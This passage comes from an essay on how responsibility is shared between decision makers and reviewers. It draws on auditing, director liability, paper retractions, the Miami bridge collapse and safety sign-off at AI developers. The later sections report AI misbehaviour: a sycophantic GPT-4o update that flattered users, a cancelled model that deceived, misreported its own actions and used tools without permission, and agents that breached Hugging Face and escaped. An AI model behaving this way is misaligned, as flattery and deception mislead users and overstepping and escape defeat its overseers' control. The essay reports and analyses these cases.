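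The auditing record therefore suggests that a qualified reviewer's approval does not protect the partner from being penalised, and that the reviewer can also face a career-changing penalty. It remains unknown whether the partner's penalty would have been heavier if the reviewer's expertise had been less similar.

### When directors can rely on an expert

US company law gives more protection to people who rely on others. Directors approve mergers, accounts and executive pay without doing the underlying work. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where Section 141(e) of the corporate law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, its board committees or outside experts. When directors rely on an outside expert, they must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with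 reasonable care.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that shareholders can overcome this protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not really rely on the expert, or that the board overlooked something so obvious that doing so was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. A director who approved an AI release on a safety expert's advice might have to argue that the need to test the email connection was not that obvious.

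Relying on an expert makes most sense for a director who knows less than the expert. In its 2004 ruling on Emerging Communications, a telecommunications company, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a director who knew at least as much. Jeffrey Prosser, who controlled the company, had bought out its other shareholders for $10.25 a share. An investment bank had advised a committee of directors that the price was fair, but the court valued the shares at $38.05.

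One of the directors, Salvatore Muoio, worked in investment advice and knew the telecommunications sector well. The court thought his expertise was at least equal to the bank's. It concluded that he had known or had strong reason to believe that the price was unfair, and held him personally liable. Three other outside directors, who lacked his specialist knowledge, did not have to pay damages because the shareholders had not proved that they acted disloyally or in bad faith.

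In this case, similar expertise made the decision maker more accountable, as the rival claim predicts. The bank's opinion could help a director who couldn't check it, but not one who could see that it was wrong. By the same reasoning, a reviewer from a safety lead's own specialism might protect her less from blame than one whose field she doesn't understand.

But the court inferred that Muoio had understood the problem and voted for the deal anyway, either to protect his business interests with Prosser or because he consciously disregarded his duty to the other shareholders. His expertise mattered as evidence of what he knew. The invented safety lead never thought of the email connection. Her expertise could make a court less willing to believe that, but it would not turn an honest oversight into disloyalty. In 2009, in a case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery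 declined to hold directors to a higher standard of oversight just because they were experts.

An SEC rule from 2003 gives financial experts on audit committees a separate protection. US public companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes at least one such expert, but designating a director as the expert does not by itself increase that director's duties or liability. This removes a reason for qualified people to refuse the title. The designation does not reduce the other members' duties or liability either, so they cannot leave the accounts to the expert. A court can still ask what the expert actually knew, as happened to Muoio.

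### What happens to directors' careers

Outside directors seldom face legal penalties for accounting failures, but they can lose their positions. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 companies that corrected their published earnings between 1997 and 2001. He found few penalties from lawsuits or the SEC. Within three years, 48% of outside directors had left the companies that corrected their earnings downwards, compared with 33% at companies with similar performance but no such correction, and 18% at companies where the correction was only technical.

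Directors of the companies that had overstated their earnings also lost seats on other boards. They lost more seats when the error was more serious, and audit committee members lost more than other directors. Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial Fraud, Director Reputation, and Shareholder Wealth*, found a slightly different pattern after shareholders sued companies for fraud. Outside directors were no more likely than usual to leave the company that was sued, but they did lose seats on other boards. In both studies, other companies seem to have thought less of the directors after the failure.

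Directors lost positions even though the whole board and the auditors had missed the misstatement, which counts against the idea that a shared error protects everyone's reputation. A director who missed it alone might have lost more, but the evidence on boards does not include that comparison. The heavier losses among audit committee members could reflect their generally greater knowledge of accounting, which would make their failure more surprising, or their more direct duty to oversee the accounts. The second explanation would apply even if they had no special expertise.

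### When a co-author's standing matters

Retractions in science allow a more precise measurement of how people with different reputations fare after the same failure. A retraction applies to all of a paper's authors, and readers often cannot tell who was at fault. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) examined 276 retractions of team-written papers, with 732 authors in total. They excluded authors with more than one retraction and papers whose authors had reported the error themselves.

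The researchers measured reputation by how often other scientists cited the authors' earlier papers. The content of those papers had not changed, so a drop in citations would suggest that readers now trusted the authors less. The researchers matched each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had followed a similar citation pattern before the retraction, then compared the two groups' citations afterwards.

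Citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 4.8% in the first two years, relative to the matched papers, and by 13.0% after five years or more. Eminent authors, those in the top tenth by a common index of publications and citations, lost little or nothing. Less eminent authors lost a lot, and they lost most when they had an eminent co-author. An ordinary author whose co-authors all had no previous publications lost 88% less than one whose co-authors had all published before.

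Jin and colleagues suggest that readers use their existing beliefs about each author to work out who was probably at fault. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose exactly one of two authors made the error, and that beforehand readers put the chance of such an error at 1% for an eminent author, 5% for an ordinary one and 10% for a newcomer. Readers should then put the chance that an ordinary author made the error at 84% if the co-author is eminent, 50% if the co-author is also ordinary and 32% if the co-author is a newcomer.

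In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a second person's mistake can excuse the first person's. Readers of a retracted paper instead see one failure and look for the person responsible. A missed risk in an AI release could prompt either reaction. If observers see two experts who were both misled, the safety lead's reputation may hardly suffer. If they think someone must have been careless and the reviewer is famous, they may blame the safety lead. However, the retraction study measured standing, not expertise.

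Co-authors also produce a paper together, while a reviewer comes in later and signs for a separate task. A good record of who ran which tests would leave observers with less to guess. Jin and colleagues found that an author's previous reputation stopped mattering among people with several retractions, where it was obvious who was guilty. They say this partly explains a contrasting result by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that eminent scientists suffered more than others after fraud or misconduct. That research mostly compared the principal investigators of different papers.

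Lost citations are also a fairly mild penalty. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that researchers often stop publishing altogether after a retraction, especially if they have less experience. The main danger for a junior safety lead with a famous reviewer could therefore be that her career ends while his continues. She may be able to reduce that danger by reporting the error herself. Earlier research that Jin and colleagues cite found no loss of citations when authors reported their own errors, perhaps because readers took them for honest mistakes.

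## Does an independent reviewer keep accountability clearer?

If a company worries that its safety lead and her reviewer will cover for each other or overlook the same things, it can look for a more independent reviewer. This could be someone with nothing to gain from the release, or someone who relies on different training, methods or evidence. It is hard to find someone independent in both ways who still understands the work, because the people best able to check a specialist tend to be her colleagues, friends or rivals.

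### Reviewers with ties to the decision maker

Jones, Strand Norman and Rose (2011), in *Are Engagement Quality Reviews Really Objective?*, tested whether audit reviewers are more lenient with a partner they have ties to. In the study, a client's managers did not want to tell investors about a contingent liability, a debt the company would owe only if something uncertain happened, such as losing a lawsuit. The partner had sided with the managers, and participants reviewed that decision. Some reviewers worked in the partner's own office, while others came from the firm's national office and had no ties to the partner.

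Reviewers from the partner's own office and from the national office both challenged the partner and recommended disclosure, although Jones and colleagues had reason to expect more leniency from the partner's own office. When the liability was unlikely to materialise, the national office reviewers were less likely than those from the partner's office to call for disclosure. Both groups agreed with the partner on whether the company had to record the liability as a debt in its accounts.

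The national office reviewers may have been right, because US accounting rules do not generally require a company to disclose a possible loss if the chance of it is remote. A firm's national office usually handles its hardest technical questions, so its reviewers may have known the rule better. If so, the experiment compared different levels of expertise as well as independence. The ties were also fairly weak because the colleague was imaginary. A real reviewer has to keep working near the partner after disagreeing.

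A reviewer's ties to the decision maker matter more when the decision maker controls the reviewer's career. In July 2025, the PCAOB (2025) sanctioned the firm Michael Coglianese CPA over its reviews of 17 engagements for brokers and dealers. The reviewer was a senior manager, although the rules require a partner or someone of equivalent rank. He reported to the engagement partner, who also set his pay and rated his performance. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm accepted a censure and a $50,000 fine and agreed to improve its quality controls.

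The arrangement itself was the violation, so the PCAOB did not have to show that the reviewer had missed anything. If he had, the partner could have pointed out that a second person approved the audit. The reviewer, a senior manager, could have replied that refusing would have meant defying the partner, who set his pay. A tribunal that judges individuals by what they did would then have had to decide how free the reviewer was to refuse. A reviewer whose income does not depend on the partner does not have that excuse, so independence of interest does make his own responsibility clearer.

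An independent reviewer's approval may give the decision maker a better defence against blame for a missed risk. Mock jurors were more lenient towards auditors whose valuation specialist came from outside the firm.

### How much the reviewer should know

Danielle Li's research on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, gives an idea of what an organisation loses by choosing reviewers further from the subject. Li analysed more than 100,000 grant applications, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), and counted how many members of each review committee did research related to the applicant's. Because funding itself leads to publications, she measured quality by the publications and citations that came from the preliminary results in each application, which scientists usually publish whether or not the project is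 funded.

Each additional permanent committee member who worked on related research raised an application's chance of funding by 3% and made the committee over 50% more sensitive to the application's quality. Reviewers close to the topic were therefore both more biased and better informed. Li concluded that, for an average committee trying to fund work that other scientists will cite, the benefit of the information outweighed the harm from the bias. She warned that strict rules on conflicts of interest could lose too much of that information, though she thought the balance might be different in financial regulation.

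Li's findings on grant competitions don't fully apply to safety reviews, because she judged quality partly by citations, which come largely from people in the same field. If everyone in a field has the same blind spot, they may fund mistaken work and then cite it, and by her measure that would look like good judgement. Her study is good evidence that specialists can tell strong work from weak by their field's own standards, but it could not have detected errors the whole field shares.

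Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When Experts Become Liabilities*, studied the boards of local US banks. They found that under high uncertainty, such as during fast growth, banks were more likely to fail if a larger share of their directors were bankers by profession. They suggest that such directors can be overconfident, set in their ways and slow to challenge one another. Banks with riskier plans may also have recruited more bankers, which is difficult to rule out completely without an experiment. We also can't tell from a bank's failure who was blamed for it.

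The two studies are compatible. A specialist who joins a mixed committee brings knowledge that the others lack, while one who joins a board full of specialists may mostly repeat what the other members already think. A safety lead and a reviewer from her own specialism resemble the board of specialists, because they have the same kind of expertise.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much competence is worth giving up for a different point of view. When able people share errors, a reviewer from the safety lead's specialism misses 35% of all flaws but 46% of the flaws she missed. A reviewer from another field whose errors are unrelated to hers would catch more of what she missed as long as he misses fewer than 46% of all flaws, even if he is a worse tester overall than the specialist.

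A reviewer's competence also limits what he can be held accountable for. An aviation safety expert who has never heard of hidden instructions in emails can fairly say that he could not have prevented the harm. Such a reviewer shares fewer of the safety lead's blind spots, but he may understand too little to be at fault for a missed risk. The safety lead could then have to answer for it alone, and she might also have to explain why she relied on someone who could not follow the test results.

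The company can partly avoid this trade-off, because a reviewer's expertise can overlap with the safety lead's in some ways and not others. A reviewer who has worked as a tester but writes his own prompts knows enough to be held accountable for a missed risk, and he doesn't depend on the safety lead's collection of prompts. He could still share habits of thought that they both learned in training.

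### Whether to publish each reviewer's conflicts

If the best-informed reviewers also have the strongest conflicts of interest, an organisation could use them anyway and publish those conflicts. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) presents a model in which this weakens the reviewers' incentive to be honest.

In the model, each member of a panel of experts files a sealed yes-or-no report under their own name, for instance on whether a product is safe. Each has a conflict of interest that favours one answer and is privately worse off for contradicting it. An auditor then publishes either nothing about the conflicts, each expert's conflict by name, or only the number of experts whose conflicts favour each answer. The experts know in advance which of these the auditor will publish. The truth eventually comes out, and observers revise their opinion of each expert's ability.

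If observers know that an expert has a conflict of interest, she has an excuse for following her interest when her evidence contradicts it. They will reason that someone with her ties would probably have given the same answer whatever her ability, so they learn little about her ability from a wrong answer.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all experts are able. Able experts read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, and the rest 60%. When the evidence conflicts with their interest, experts follow the evidence one time in five. If the auditor names each conflict, observers will on average put the probability that an expert is able at 0.500 if she follows the evidence and 0.491 if she follows her interest. If the auditor publishes nothing, the figures are 0.512 and 0.482. Following the evidence therefore raises that probability by 0.009 when observers know about her conflict and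 by 0.030 when they don't.

The contrast grows as honesty gets rarer. On a very large panel where experts nearly always follow their interests, the reputational gain from following the evidence is four times as great when no conflicts are published as when every conflict is named. It is five times as great when the auditor publishes only how many experts lean each way, not which ones. An unexpected report then makes observers reconsider who has which conflict across the whole panel, which adds to the reward for following the evidence.

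The size of the panel makes a big difference. The table applies Lukyanov and Salakhov's formula to several panel sizes, scaled so that the gain is 1 when every conflict is named.

| Experts on the panel | Every conflict named | Nothing published | Only the count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | just over 4 |
| Very many | 1 | 4 | 5 |

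With one expert, the count reveals that expert's conflict. Publishing the count is better than publishing nothing only on panels of ten or more, and few companies would ask ten people to review a product release. The count has another advantage over secrecy, though. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for any given behaviour by the experts, the count and the named reports together are as useful for working out the truth as a full list of who has which conflict.

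The model also assumes that the conflicts stay confidential, which is unrealistic inside a company where everyone knows who is friends with whom. The 1:4:5 comparison applies only when honesty is rare. If experts always follow their evidence, naming the conflicts does not change their incentives. Even where publishing the count makes some honesty possible, an outcome in which everyone follows their interests can also occur. Lukyanov and Salakhov have no data on real panels.

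Their definition of a conflict includes a commitment to a particular method, if it predictably favours one answer. But each expert in the model has separate evidence, so the model does not cover two testers who miss the same flaw because they ran the same prompts. The excuse works only on observers judging ability. The mock-jury experiment on audit committees suggests that people judging honesty may be harsher when they learn of a conflict.

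### A bridge with an outside reviewer

On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot concrete footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto an eight-lane road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. A separate engineering firm had reviewed and certified the design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined how both the designer and the reviewer had missed the danger.

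FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge with a single row of concrete supports along the centre, so the failure of any one would bring down the whole span. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), FIGG badly underestimated the force on a joint where one of the diagonal supports met the deck, and overestimated the joint's strength. Some of FIGG's computer models had given reasonable estimates of the force, but its engineers did not always use them. Someone could therefore have found the danger before construction.

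Because the design was unusual, Florida required an independent peer review. The state's manual described this as verifying the design with different programs and processes from the designer's, not just checking the designer's calculations. That comes close to requiring independence of knowledge. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review and had budgeted nothing for an outside firm. In June 2016, the state told FIGG it had to hire one.

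Louis Berger bid $110,000 and stressed that this would pay for a very thorough review. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. A day after FIGG listed the bids, Louis Berger had lowered its fee to $61,000, and both companies confirmed that the work was unchanged. Louis Berger also shortened its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

The work did change, however. Louis Berger's engineer used different software from FIGG, as the rules required, but he modelled only the finished bridge, not the stages of construction, and he did not analyse the forces at the joints. The bridge failed at a joint during construction. He told the NTSB that he had suggested analysing the joints but FIGG had not agreed to the time and money this would take, and that the construction stages were "not part of our scope". The NTSB found that the applicable design rules required a check of those stages, and it found no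 evidence that anyone had revised the scope in the contract.

Louis Berger nevertheless submitted sealed letters certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. It was not qualified to do so. In 2013, the state had turned down its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the required experience. The state's website later mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. FIGG relied on the listing without asking for the official letter, and the state did not check its own records when the certificates arrived.

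The pressure on the reviewer's fee points to a conflict of interest more than a shared blind spot. FIGG, the firm under review, had chosen its reviewer and negotiated the price. Although the builder later agreed to cover the cost, Louis Berger had to satisfy FIGG to get the job. The reviewer used his own model and, by his own account, wanted to look at the joints, but he did not examine them. If he had examined them and made FIGG's mistake, the case would be good evidence that people with similar expertise make correlated errors.

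### Who answered for the bridge

The NTSB named FIGG's errors as the probable cause of the collapse and Louis Berger's inadequate review as a contributing factor. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The penalties therefore came from elsewhere and took different forms for the two firms.

In 2020, federal highway officials suspended FIGG and Denney Pate, its lead engineer on the project, from federally funded work, and a judge refused to lift the suspension while they fought it, according to ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*. CBS News' *FIU bridge collapse leads to legal fight* reports that a 2021 bar keeps FIGG off such projects until 2029. Officials later proposed to bar its owner, Linda Figg, and nine affiliated companies. She and the companies were still in court in April 2026, according to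 Justia's *Linda Figg, et al v. Federal Highway Administration, et al* (2026). The Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2022) recorded that Pate gave up his Florida licence and waived the right to reapply.

Victims and their families sued Louis Berger. It was the only defendant to stay out of a $103 million settlement, and it prepared to argue at trial that others were liable, according to NBC Miami's *Last FIU Bridge Defendant Settles With Three Victims*. FIGG blamed the builder, MCM, for improper construction. MCM sued Louis Berger for $15 million over the review, The Real Deal (2020) reported. A judge then allowed one victim's family to seek punitive damages from Louis Berger for failing to catch FIGG's errors. Louis Berger settled with the family weeks before the trial. The amount is confidential, according to NBC Miami's *Family of FIU Bridge Collapse Victim Settles Suit Against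 Engineering Firm*.

FIGG and Pate received severe penalties despite having an outside reviewer. The penalties might have been harsher without one, but a single case can't show that. The public also can't compare what each firm paid for its part in the failure, because Louis Berger's settlements are confidential.

It remained unclear how much work Louis Berger had taken on. The construction magazine ENR noted that Louis Berger's certificates did not mention the intermediate phases of construction but stated that its work complied with the contract and the state's manual. Louis Berger could cite its fee, which covered only part of the work, but FIGG had a certificate covering the whole design. In June 2019, according to ENR, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote that FIGG had known about the gap because Louis Berger had set its scope to fit the money FIGG allocated.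 OSHA later amended the section on the peer review in its *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019), so this may not be its final view.

Others may have relied on the certificate without knowing what it left out. The university had no licensed engineers on its staff to check the design, so the reviewer's certificate was one of the few assurances it had. A lawyer for one of the injured told ENR that the reviewer's silence "gave everybody a false sense of safety". He was arguing for his client, and the NTSB did not try to measure whether the review made anyone less careful.

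The review had also ended long before the most obvious warning, the cracks that opened near the joint in the three weeks before the collapse. They were more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept. FIGG, MCM, the university and the inspection firm all documented them, yet none took responsibility for declaring them unacceptable, and nobody closed the road. On the morning of the collapse, Pate told the others there was no safety concern. The bridge fell while workers were tightening steel rods in the cracked section, under a plan that no independent engineer had reviewed. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it connected its model to customers' email accounts a month after a reviewer had approved the model.

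After the collapse, the NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers of such bridges to check the forces at every joint and prove they are qualified. Kenneth Rubinstein, a lawyer who spoke to ENR, described a simpler precaution, in which reviewers state plainly what they have not examined. He thought Louis Berger would struggle to defend itself by saying it had never verified every phase, and that pleading a small fee would count against it. If the safety lead's reviewer had written that he had tested the model only on its own, she would have had to decide whether to test the email connection or release the model without that test, and either way there would have been a record of who made the choice.

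Some engineers want to limit the reviewer's liability instead. According to ENR, most US states give physicians legal immunity for peer reviews, but only Missouri and Kansas give it to engineers. Immunity would make liability for a missed risk clearer, because all of it would fall on the designer. It might also make reviewers more willing to criticise a design. But a reviewer who cannot be sued has one less reason to turn down a fee too small to cover checking the joints.

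## Inside AI developers, who signs off on safety and who answers for a missed risk?

A developer can require a new review whenever a product changes, so that an old approval doesn't carry over to a version it never covered. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules on its models' most dangerous capabilities, does this in part. It calls for a new assessment when significant new features mean that earlier reports on a model no longer apply. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

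But the framework concerns only severe harm and tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. A model that forwards one customer's private records does far less harm than that. A committee following these rules could review the invented safety lead's model before release without ever discussing the email attack.

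### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off computer systems, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The company has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The document is less definite about who does the reviewing. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

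Under the Preparedness Framework, staff test the model and compile a report on its capabilities and, if it may be dangerous, a second on its safeguards. The second report describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and any notable gaps in the information. The advisory group reads the reports and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

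OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a reviewer without a veto. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". By contrast, an audit firm cannot let a client use a report until the engagement quality reviewer approves it. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the group's responsibility for a missed risk depends on whether the chief executive would have listened to an objection.

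An objection could still matter, because OpenAI documents the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. If the mock-jury experiments on radiologists carry over to AI developers, a chief executive might hesitate to overrule a written objection that could later be used in court.

The leaders who receive the group's advice also appoint its members, for one-year terms that they can renew, and its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. The US audit regulator penalised the Coglianese firm because a reviewer depended on the decision maker in a similar way. No such rule binds AI developers, and appointing people to a committee gives less control than setting their pay. But the same reasoning suggests that a member who could lose the seat by objecting lacks full independence of interest.

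Under the framework, the group should have "a diversity of perspectives". The membership rules set no minimum qualification, unlike the audit standard, and they don't require members to use different methods from the staff who ran the tests. The group may consult outside specialists, in biology for example, who need not know much about AI. These specialists could bring independent knowledge, but the group doesn't have to consult them. Members mostly work from reports written by the company's own staff, so even a member with unusual training would share a source of information with everyone else.

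These roles may be about to change. In August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

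The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists three approvers in the proposed guidelines: the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. The guidelines also provide for written dissents. If all three must approve, any of them can stop a run, and the other two signatures do not reduce that person's causal responsibility. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. Another reason to widen the list is that three senior people who read the same team's results may overlook the same gap, so the third signature probably adds less protection than the first.

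The guidelines and the framework assign these tasks to positions rather than named people. Outsiders can usually find out who holds a position, but they can't tell from the rules what that person read before approving.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to write Risk Reports and sets procedures for them. It also sets rules for selecting external reviewers, the access they get and what their reviews contain. Executives must approve the reports, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a comparison of what the leading developers publish about safety.

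Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the company's record of changes. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. At OpenAI, the people who make the decision choose the internal reviewers. Anthropic's arrangement gives people other than the decision-makers a say over external reviewers, which helps with independence of interest. It does not by itself bring in reviewers with different training, since the trustees could approve a specialist who uses the same tests as Anthropic's staff.

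Anthropic has also gone further than most in attaching safety decisions to one person. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could report breaches anonymously. The chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had publicly named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post, so anyone could find out who had approved a model. But the sign-off was not independent, because a co-founder has a large stake in the company and a chief science officer knows the work in much the same way as the people who did it.

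Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates measuring a risk from accepting it. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes a process that starts with early-warning tests. Staff then assess the risk without safeguards, add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and the company decides whether to accept it. In the February 2025 version, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, that body could block a release. But because the rule gave this power to a committee, no individual's approval was decisive on paper.

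METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, noted in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that all three developers had said early on in their policies that they intended to explore oversight of these procedures by boards or third parties.

### A release that went ahead despite doubts

OpenAI has described one missed risk in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

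Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

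A shared blind spot explains only part of this failure. The automated evaluations and the user trial both missed the excessive flattery. The evaluations didn't test for it, and people often enjoy flattery, so users' approval could not reveal that there was too much. But the testers, who used a different method, noticed something, so OpenAI had some independent evidence and gave it too little weight.

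The bridge reviewer in Miami was in a similar position. By his own account, he suggested analysing the joints, but FIGG would not pay for it. In both cases, someone had begun to ask the right question but had no power to insist on an answer. The testers' concern was also vague, so a reasonable person could have overruled it. The information about the testers comes from OpenAI's own account, which might not include a clearer warning that someone had ignored.

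OpenAI used "we" throughout its account. It accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly, but did not name the person who had approved the launch or anyone who had argued against it. In Bovens's terms, the organisation answered for its members. Outsiders could not judge whether the decision maker deserved more blame than the testers, or whether anyone's standing inside the company had suffered.

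The changes that followed were mostly about the power to stop a launch. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. It also planned to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before release and to test for sycophancy. A tester with the same vague doubt would find it easier to delay a launch, and a decision maker who overruled the doubt would have less of an excuse.

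### A release that review stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking the user's permission, and to try to use outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

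Two differences could explain why review stopped this release and not the earlier one. The testers of GPT-4o had an impression, while Jain could point to test scores that had fallen since the previous model. A drop in a score is easier to defend in a meeting than a feeling, and it does not depend on who reports it. Jain also headed the company's safety work, so she was much more likely to be heard.

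Circumstances had also changed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reports that it tightened its safeguards and alignment requirements afterwards. It had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after a further escape. Another embarrassing failure would have harmed the company far more than one in 2025, and delay did little harm because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Two cases are too few to show whether better reviewers, clearer evidence or greater fear of the consequences made the difference.

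Even after cancelling this release, OpenAI may learn whether the objectors were right. It hopes to train future models from the same base model, so its staff can keep studying the faults that worried them. In Liu and Sanyal's model, by contrast, a cancellation hides whether the objectors were right.

Jain gave the reasons for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra under her own name, but the reasons for launching the GPT-4o update appeared without anyone's name. The difference may be accidental, but it fits safety leads' incentives, since explaining a cautious decision helps their reputation and explaining a failure can only hurt it. Outsiders are therefore likely to know more about who stopped a release than about who approved one.

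Time pressure is another possible explanation for missed risks, as it was in auditing. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, a reviewer with different training would also miss risks, because they would have no more time.

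### Who has faced a penalty

Public authorities have mostly pursued the company rather than individuals. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and criticised a culture that put growth and speed before safety and accountability. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. A complaint about a company's culture does not require anyone to establish who overlooked what.

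At least one lawsuit has also named an individual. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They named Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant and alleged that he had overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its first release in 2024. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. The parents accuse Altman of going ahead after others had asked for more testing, not of honestly missing a danger that a reviewer also missed. In the Emerging Communications case, Muoio paid because the court inferred that he had understood the problem, and the parents' argument similarly depends on what Altman heard before deciding.

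In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, but not for missing a risk. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, and the other two had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, the three write that the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI replied that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

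In the same reply, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of staff who make mistakes in good faith. If it keeps that promise, a safety lead who honestly overlooks a danger will probably keep her job whether her reviewer is a fellow tester or an aviation expert. According to the letter, the company also used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what is allowed may consult fewer outsiders, who are the people most likely to notice what their own team has missed.

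Unlike auditors and engineers, people who approve AI models need no licence, so no professional body can take one away. The US audit regulator can bar a partner from auditing public companies, and Pate gave up his Florida engineering licence after the bridge collapse. At an AI developer, the formal penalty for an individual depends almost entirely on the employer, unless a court intervenes.

### What the law requires, and of whom

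The main laws on advanced AI place duties on companies. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers. The European Union's AI Act regulates a model's *provider*, the company or other body that places it on the market. A provider can sign a code of practice to show how it complies.

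OpenAI's allocation of duties follows this pattern. OpenAI says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. On who approves a release, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, the chief executive or a designee decides.

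The European code covers a company's internal roles in more detail than the American laws do. Signatories are expected to define who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that the system functions. A chief risk officer could do the supporting and monitoring, for instance, and a head of internal audit the checking. This resembles the separation between a decision maker and a reviewer. But the code distributes tasks and resources and leaves the legal penalty with the provider, so a manager named as a risk's owner does not become personally liable for it under the code.

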